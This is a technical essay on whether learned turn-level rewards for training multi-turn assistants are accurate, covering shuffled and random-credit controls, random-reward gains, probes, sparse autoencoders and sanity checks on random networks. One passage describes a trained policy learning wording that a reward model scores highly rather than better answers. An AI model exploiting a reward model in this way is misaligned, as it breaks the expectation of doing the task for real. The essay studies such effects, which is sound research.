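If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, a true contribution of 20 points looks like 16. More rollouts can make that estimate more precise but can't bring it back to 20. Random mistakes shrink all contributions by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. A judge that consistently prefers a certain style can change the order, because turns that introduce that style will seem to contribute more than they do.

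## Whether training on the turn rewards shows that they are right

Turn rewards exist to train an assistant, so an obvious way to judge them is by the assistant they produce. If a policy improves more with turn rewards than with the plain outcome, the rewards seem to contain information about which turns helped. Lee and colleagues make this inference about the reward models they fitted to video conversations. They argue that if training on a reward function makes an agent more conversational, the rewards must contain accurate and valuable signals.

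If training on ITPO's turn rewards works, that is some evidence that the rewards are right. In most reinforcement learning, the update for a turn depends on that turn's reward plus all later rewards, so moving credit from one turn to the next often changes little. With the two algorithms that Wang and colleagues use most, the update depends only on the turn's own reward, so misplaced credit should harm training.

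Both algorithms compare the eight conversations that start from the same prompt. RLOO takes a turn's reward and subtracts the average reward of the same-numbered turn in the other seven conversations. GRPO subtracts the average over all eight and divides by their standard deviation.

### ITPO's training results

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with several kinds of reward. The "shared outcome" gives every token the conversation's final score. The "random split" divides that score among the turns using random weights. The judge model reads the finished conversation along with the correct solution, target document or diagnosis, and assigns each turn a share. The table shows test scores out of 100 after the length penalty.

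| Reward | Math, RLOO | Math, GRPO | Writing, RLOO | Writing, GRPO | Medical, RLOO | Medical, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | 21.8 | 21.4 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Random split | 24.0 | 20.7 | 33.5 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| Judge model | 22.6 | 22.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| PRIME (token rewards) | 21.5 | 24.5 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| ITPO | 26.1 | 23.5 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
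| Norm-ITPO | 29.3 | 26.8 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 66.1 | 68.7 |

Norm-ITPO beat both the shared outcome and the random split in all six columns, leading the random split by 1.9 to 10.0 points. In a third set of runs, which used PPO and a value model, Norm-ITPO raised the score by 3.4 to 4.7 points, but those runs did not include a random split.

The first column also shows that, with RLOO on math, random weights trained a better assistant than rewards from a judge that was given the conversation and the correct answer. Random weights contain no information about which turns helped, so a higher training score doesn't show that the rewards are more accurate.

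Part of ITPO's gain comes from shorter output, because the score drops by about 5 points for every thousand tokens. On math, ITPO had the same accuracy as the shared outcome (29.1% with RLOO and 26.4% with GRPO) and scored higher only because its output was shorter (580 tokens against 1,440 with RLOO). Norm-ITPO did raise accuracy. With RLOO, it scored 5.3 points above the random split, of which 2.5 came from higher accuracy (32.5% against 30.0%) and the rest from shorter output.

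On document writing, the output became longer instead. With RLOO, Norm-ITPO's policy wrote 1,040 tokens, compared with 420 for the policy trained on the shared outcome. Standard BLEU penalises drafts shorter than the target, so longer drafts could explain some of the gain, but not all of it. The random split's policy wrote 860 tokens, and its BLEU score was only half a point above that of the shared outcome's policy.

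The math gains are also uncertain. The printed accuracies fit 1,600 test conversations, which would be 32 attempts at each of 50 problems. If all 1,600 were independent, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. But Wang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0 for both the policy and the simulated user during evaluation, so repeated attempts at a problem should be nearly identical. With only 50 independent attempts, the standard error could be as high as 9 points, though testing both methods on the same problems would reduce it. The table also gives only one number per method and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The consistency across six columns is better evidence than any single gap.

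### What the random split controls for

Norm-ITPO and the random split both multiply the outcome by positive weights that add up to 1, so comparing them controls for the effects that any such split would have. One such effect is a bonus for short conversations. A successful three-turn conversation gives each turn a third of the outcome on average, while a five-turn one gives each a fifth. RLOO and GRPO compare turns at the same position, so they favour the shorter conversation.

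The random split is also a weak baseline because it adds noise. In a four-turn conversation, each weight averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.19. If 30% of math conversations succeed, differences in outcome explain about 54% of the variation in a turn's reward, and the random weights produce the rest. In document writing, if outcomes average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, differences in outcome explain only about 11%.

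When all eight conversations have the same outcome, the shared outcome produces no update, which is sensible because comparing them teaches nothing. The random split still gives the turns different rewards, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales those differences up to the usual size. This may be why the random split did worse than the shared outcome on all three tasks with GRPO.

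A set of weights could therefore beat the random split just by being steadier. An exactly equal split would be steady and contain no information about the turns. With GRPO, and conversations of the same length, it is the same as the shared outcome. More generally, suppose the weight for turn k is always c_k, whatever the turn says. If μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's outcomes, the GRPO update for conversation i uses

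(c_k R_i − c_k μ) / (c_k σ) = (R_i − μ) / σ

With GRPO the weight cancels, so a fixed preference for certain positions can't explain why Norm-ITPO beat the shared outcome, at least among conversations with the same number of turns. Its weights must have differed between conversations in some useful way, perhaps because of the turns' content or their length. With RLOO the weight does not cancel, so position alone could make a difference by giving some turns larger updates.

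### Shuffled and position-average weights

Two further controls would test what the learned weights add. In both, the reward model would train as usual, and the experimenter would change only the weights that reach the policy.

The first control shuffles the learned weights among the turns of each conversation. This keeps the outcome and how much of the credit goes to a few turns, but removes the link between each weight and its turn. The second replaces each weight with the average learned weight for its position across many conversations with the same number of turns. This keeps any general preference for early or late turns but ignores the content of individual turns.

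Here is how they would change the weights of a four-turn conversation. The learned weights come from the earlier worked example, and the position averages and borrowed weights are invented.

| Weights | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Shuffled | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Position average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Borrowed from another conversation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

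If training the policy with shuffled weights worked as well as training it with the learned ones, it would not matter which turn received the credit. If training with the position averages worked equally well, the reward model's scoring of individual turns would add nothing to training.

The position averages are smoother than real weights, and with GRPO they reduce to the shared outcome. A useful variant, shown in the last row, borrows the whole set of weights from a conversation about a different problem. Borrowed weights keep the position pattern, the concentration and the variation between conversations. If the learned weights still did better, they must depend on something in the turns themselves. That could be length, so the experimenter should also try weights calculated from position and length together.

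### An experiment that shuffled the credit

*Coverage, Not Targeting* reports a shuffled control of this kind for a customer-service agent. After each run, a program measures how close the shop's database is to the required state. For each seed, the researchers collected one batch of runs and used it to make one policy update with each way of assigning credit, so all versions learned from the same text.

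Giving every turn the same credit raised the agent's test score from 0.522 to 0.563. Crediting the turns where the database had moved towards the goal lowered it to 0.510. When the researchers moved the same credit to random turns, the score was 0.513. The random version had four seeds instead of five, and on those four it scored 0.014 higher than the targeted version, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. That interval is too wide to show that the two are equal, but the results show no sign that targeting the turns where the database moved towards the goal helped.

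The paper's explanation is that the credit was too concentrated. A successful run needed five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer and the order before making an exchange. In 98% of runs, only one turn changed the measured progress, so the essential look-ups received no credit. In an artificial version of the task, concentrated credit beat equal credit only when the checker could verify at least about 80% of the necessary steps.

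Norm-ITPO's weights are less extreme. The effective number of turns sharing the credit, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 2.7 for the learned weights in the table. The result therefore doesn't predict what would happen with ITPO, but it shows that a sensible rule for choosing turns can train no better than a shuffled version of itself, which nobody would have noticed without the control.

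The unit that receives the credit can also change the result, even when the information stays the same. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, measures progress after each turn. The researchers compared crediting this progress to the whole turn with spreading it gradually over the turn's tokens. Crediting whole turns scored 8.3 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter one. ITPO's lead over PRIME's token rewards could likewise come partly from the choice of unit.

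### Gains from random rewards

The random split still uses the true outcome, so the policy learns which conversations succeeded. Other researchers have removed that information too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, includes a well-known result with the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewards assigned at random improved its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

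Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits the size of each update by "clipping" it, and this may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
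- Strong models may benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. Supporters of this view calculate that clipping has too small an effect, and they report gains in other model families.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* adds evidence that none of these is sufficient. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each source of answers. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main training, and the other from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on a more selective mix of data.

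| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so the difference can't come from how many wrong answers happened to be rewarded. The arithmetic problems were newly generated, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain all of the gains.

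In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, some runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They argue that the prompt can elicit a skill the model already has, and that random updates sometimes make that skill easier to use.

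These results matter for ITPO because all its policies are Qwen models, and its tutoring problems come from MATH, the same collection as MATH-500. A gain that any training would produce should help every method in ITPO's results table, so it does not alone explain why Norm-ITPO came first. But the reward schemes produce updates that differ in size and noise, which could change how much each method benefits. Wang and colleagues could measure this by keeping Norm-ITPO's weights and replacing the outcome with a coin toss. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward baselines in general, along with tests on more than one model family and on problems published after the model's training data.

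The experiments also show that a single run can be misleading. At one checkpoint that started at 13.5%, random rewards gave an average gain of 26.8 points, but most of it came from four of the eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points.

### Step rewards for agents

iStar, from Liu and colleagues, is the method most similar to ITPO that has detailed ablations. It applies the log-ratio reward to each step of an agent's run. Liu and colleagues tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping website, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The numbers are success rates in percent.

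| Reward | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (RLOO) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Outcome plus the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| Learned step rewards, added to the outcome before comparison | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Learned token rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Learned step rewards, compared separately (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The methods in the third and last rows both use learned step rewards, but they differ by almost 8 points on WebShop. What separates them is the stage at which Liu and colleagues combine these rewards with the outcome. In iStar, they standardise the two signals separately across a group of runs and then add them. A large share of the benefit therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards.

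The puzzle's own step rewards come straight from the rules of the game, so they contain no learning error, but they improved success by only 1.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the learned rewards. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned rewards are a better training signal, which seems fair. The result also means that a reward can measure something exactly and still be of little use for training.

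Each row comes from a single seed. Over three seeds, iStar averaged 86.5% on WebShop with a spread of 2.8 points, so the gap over outcome-only training is probably real, while the smaller gaps are less certain. Liu and colleagues didn't include random or shuffled step rewards, so we can't tell from the table whether the gains depend on crediting the right steps.

### When people rate the trained assistant

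Lee and colleagues used their turn reward models to train Llama 2, then asked 300 crowdworkers which replies met each of eight criteria. For three of those criteria, the table shows the percentage of replies that met each one.

| Source of the replies | Positive | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no further training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on rewards from session scores only | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
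| Trained on rewards from facial expressions only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained on rewards from both | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| The person in the recorded conversation | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

The reward model that used only session scores predicted those scores slightly better than the combined model did, but training Llama 2 on its rewards made Llama 2 worse on all three criteria. A good fit to session scores did not produce useful turn rewards here, which the theory allows.

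The crowdworkers rated new replies from the trained agents. They did not see the turn rewards or judge whether the reward model had picked out the best turns in the recordings. Their ratings also seem to depend on style. They rated the untrained model's replies above the real person's on both positivity and willingness to use the chatbot again, perhaps because transcribed speech is full of fragments such as "Uh huh". A reward model could do well on this test if training on it made an agent's replies smooth and friendly.

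*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, the later study of the same recordings, gives a clearer example of good training results without the expected turn rewards. It used the language model o3-mini to divide each session score among the turns, then trained a small reward model to imitate the result. In the version that used only the transcript, turns that pleased the listener received almost the same average reward as other turns, with a difference of −0.001, compared with 0.063 for Lee and colleagues' combined model.

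Despite this, the agents trained on the two kinds of reward were about equally good. Crowdworkers rated 25.3% of replies positive for the agent trained on transcript-only rewards, 25.7% for the agent trained on Lee and colleagues' rewards, and 22.0% for the untrained model. Facial expressions are only a rough guide to how well a turn went, and both studies trained each agent once. Still, the reward models disagreed about which turns had gone well, and this disagreement barely showed in the ratings of the trained agents.

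### Useful rewards and accurate rewards

ITPO's results contain a similar mismatch. ITPO and Norm-ITPO matched the experts' labels of the best and worst turns almost equally often, but on medical recommendation with GRPO, ITPO's policy scored 63.1 and Norm-ITPO's scored 68.7. Normalising the rewards changed how well they worked for training but barely changed how often they agreed with the experts.

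Gupta and Joshi found the same thing in studies of whole-answer rewards. One learned checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program at marking math answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet it trained better policies.

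ITPO's training results are good evidence that its turn rewards are useful with these algorithms, tasks and starting models. They are weak evidence about what the reward model responds to, because the same gain could come from a reward that tracks meaning, one that tracks length, or one that only makes updates steadier.

Researchers can learn more about this by looking at how a policy's replies change during training, because training tends to exaggerate whatever earns reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy on a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's answers. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means much of what the policy had learned was wording that the reward model scored highly. Wang and colleagues could run the same test on replies from before and after ITPO training, paraphrasing both sets in the same way and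 scoring the originals and paraphrases with one fixed copy of the reward model.

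## Looking inside the reward model

If changing a tutor's question from "How wide is the path?" to "How deep is the pond?" lowers its reward, the reward depends on something the edit changed, but the edit alone doesn't show what. The reward model might represent the fact that the student left out the width, or it might only have learned that "wide" is common in successful conversations. Inspecting the network can help identify the feature and can reveal cues that nobody thought to edit.

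### Splitting a turn reward into tokens

The simplest way to inspect a reward model is to list the token rewards that add up to a turn reward. When Wang and colleagues did this for math tutoring, the rewards for single words such as "please" kept fluctuating after the ranking of turns had settled. They conclude that summing the token rewards reduces noise.

It does, but what remains could be either a preference for certain content or a small constant bias on every token. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 affects each token's reward independently at every training step. Here are two invented cases with the same turn rewards.

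| Case | Turn A | Turn B | Average turn rewards | Chance that A ranks above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for A's content | 100 tokens, averaging 0.003 | 100 tokens, averaging 0.001 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 99.8% |
| Same bias on every token | 300 tokens, averaging 0.001 | 100 tokens, averaging 0.001 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 98% |

In both cases, single tokens would look erratic and the turn ranking would look stable. The pattern Wang and colleagues observed therefore fits a reward model that only measures length.

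Some of the fluctuation may not be noise, because training can move reward between words in a turn without changing the loss.

A researcher could distinguish the two cases in the table by ranking turns by their average reward per token. Turn A would keep its lead in the first case and lose it in the second. The researcher could also measure how much of a turn's reward comes from content words, such as names, numbers and technical terms. If a constant bias gave every token the same reward, a draft with half its tokens in content words would get half its reward from them. If 80% came from those words instead, the reward would depend on more than length. If 80% came from heading marks, bullet points and words such as "please", style would be the likelier explanation. Because positive and negative token rewards can cancel, the researcher should also report the average reward for each kind of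 token.

Even this check can mislead, because the reward for a meaningful choice may fall on a word with little meaning. Suppose the reference model begins a reply with "How" 10% of the time and the trained model does so 40% of the time, but both give "wide" the same probability after "How". At β = 0.005, "How" gets a reward of 0.005 × log 4, or about 0.007, and "wide" gets zero. These token rewards show where the reward falls, but not whether the reward model learned to favor requests for missing facts or just questions in general. A reward on "Please" could be similarly ambiguous, since the word may begin a request for information.

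### Probes and control tasks

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. For example, a researcher could label tutoring turns by whether they include a request for a missing fact, then train a probe to predict the labels from the reward model's hidden states.

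High accuracy has two possible explanations. The hidden states may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from simpler information, such as which words are present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. No linguistic knowledge helps with this task, so a probe has to memorise the words. They define

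selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

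*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

For turn rewards, the easiest thing for a probe to memorise is the turn's position. Suppose that in four-turn conversations, 80% of first turns contain a request for a missing fact, but only 20% of later turns do. A probe with 90% accuracy beats the rule "never a request" by 25 points, since that rule is right 65% of the time. But a probe that recovers only the turn's position is right 80% of the time, so the first probe's advantage over position alone is 10 points.

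*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes use more than position. The probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could beat guessing by using position alone. The control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The same control would work for per-turn rewards, with labels shuffled among turns at the same position in their conversations.

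Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. ITPO's reward model starts as a copy of a language model, the reference model, which can presumably already recognise a question. The researcher should therefore run the same probe on the reference model. If the probe does equally well there, the information was present before any training on outcomes. Even if it does better on the reward model, the reward may not use the information. To show that it does, the researcher must remove the information and measure the reward again.

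### Sparse autoencoders and removal tests

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state h into features:

h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M + b

Each d_i is a direction the autoencoder has learned, f_i is the strength of feature i for the current token, and b is a constant. There are often tens of thousands of features, many more than there are numbers in h, but only a few have a strength above zero for any one token. To name a feature, researchers read the passages where it is strongest and describe what those passages have in common, usually with the help of a language model.

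An explicit reward model computes reward = w·h + c, where w is its list of learned weights. Replacing h with the autoencoder's sum of features also splits the reward by feature, and feature i contributes f_i (w·d_i). *IR³* (2026) uses this split to produce a "scorecard" of features for each reply, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model.

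A component can contribute a lot to the reward without having a large effect on it when changed. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the rewards of two reward models among the networks' components, using about 695 pairs of better and worse replies for each model. Nadaf then copied each component's activity from one reply to the other and measured how much the reward changed. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so components with larger contributions didn't tend to have larger effects. Nadaf thinks other parts of the network probably compensate.

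In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed features from reward models and measured the effect on the models' choices. They started with 500 pairs of replies with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain text. They selected the ten features that were most strongly and consistently higher in the formatted versions, set them to zero, rebuilt the hidden states and scored new replies. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong reply has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. This is good evidence that formatting features affected the rewards. Removing features also identifies the cue more precisely than a behavioural test of style would.

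Rebuilding the hidden states changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 even when Sun and colleagues removed no features, so the right baseline for anyone copying the method is the rebuilt state with all its features. The autoencoders worked well only in the first ten layers, because they were trained on the underlying language model, not on the reward models. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, so those layers were enough for this study. Features about what a user still needs to say may be in deeper layers, in which case researchers would have to train new autoencoders on the reward model.

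*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) alters individual neurons to reduce five biases, including length bias. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety features in a reward model and tests them by making targeted changes to the preference data.

Removal tests also need a comparison with other features, because changing almost any part of a network has some effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares selected features with random ones that were active on the same multiple-choice questions. When the researchers strengthened a selected feature in three steps, the effect grew at every step in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for random features.

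The names given to features can also be wrong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and the high-reward ones are longer. As the title indicates, a feature that seems to mark good reasoning may instead mark a complete solution. The same confusion could arise with the last draft in an ITPO conversation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing the features that an earlier study had found in preference data, and many of its own features had nearly identical descriptions.

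### Plausible features in random networks

Visual explanations of image classifiers can look right even when the network's weights are random, and so can results from probes and sparse autoencoders. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions could predict which words activated each feature.

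In many settings, the features of trained and random networks got similar scores, especially in the larger models. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh noise in place of every word, the scores were near chance. A random network apparently preserves enough information about its input for an autoencoder to recover features for individual words, such as "trainers" and "small" in their examples. In trained networks, the deeper layers had more features that responded to a range of words. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find real learned features in trained networks, but that a good average score doesn't prove they have.

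A researcher could therefore find a clear "please" feature in ITPO's reward model without learning anything about its training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same check to probes. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The probes were trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the hidden states of BERT, a language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The paper notes that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

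Its remedy is a simple test. Run the same analysis on B random networks, count how many score at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The randomness can also be in the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values and compared them with fully trained ones.

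| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the network's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for removal tests, because partly random features worked just as well for editing. Changing a feature can therefore have the intended effect even when the feature is not a unit that the network itself uses. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation.

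### The smallest useful study of turn rewards

No published study appears to have used probes or sparse autoencoders to explain learned turn rewards, and the main analysis by Wang and colleagues goes no further than the token rewards. The closest work is on steps rather than conversational turns. *SPRM* (2026) probes the layers of a process reward model and finds that deeper layers better predict the final reward. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes to detect success or failure at each step of an agent's run.

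Implicit rewards are harder to inspect than explicit ones because they have no single output to split. Anything that damages the reward model also makes it worse at predicting text, which lowers the rewards. If removing a feature lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the reward for a 300-token turn falls by 0.15 at β = 0.005, regardless of what the feature represents.

The probability of a token depends on the hidden states before it, so a feature that appears only after the tutor has finished a question can't affect that question's reward. The relevant features are those that make a useful question more likely before the tutor asks it, such as a representation that the student has left something out.

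A small study could look for that feature in 100 tutoring problems from different prompts. Each problem would have two versions of the student's opening message, one that includes a needed fact and one that replaces it with an irrelevant fact of the same length. The tutor's question would ask for the needed fact in both. The quantity to explain is the gap

G = reward of the question when the fact is missing − reward when it is present

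If G is close to zero, the reward doesn't depend on whether the question was needed, and there is nothing to locate. If G is clearly positive, the researcher takes 50 of the problems and averages the difference between the reward model's hidden states for the two versions, just before the tutor's reply. Scaled to length 1, this average gives a direction u. In the other 50 problems, the researcher removes what u distinguishes by replacing each hidden state h in one layer, from that point to the end of the question, with

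h′ = h − (h·u − m) u

where m is the average of h·u over both versions. The reference model stays as it was. If G drops from 0.10 to 0.03, the direction carried about 70% of the gap.

The researcher would then repeat the removal with 19 random directions, scaled to change the hidden states by the same amount. If none of them reduces G as much as the original direction does, the formula above gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. All 20 removals require only 2,000 scorings of short conversations per layer, and no new conversations or human ratings.

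A reward model retrained on shuffled outcomes would be a useful comparison. A probe would probably detect the missing fact in that model too, because both reward models start from the same language model, but G should be close to zero. Those results would show that outcome training had taught the original reward model to use information it already had.

If removing a direction left G unchanged, the result would be harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two parts of a network each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Removing one part changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on the two together. The researcher would therefore need to try several layers and directions at once before concluding that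 the reward came from something else.
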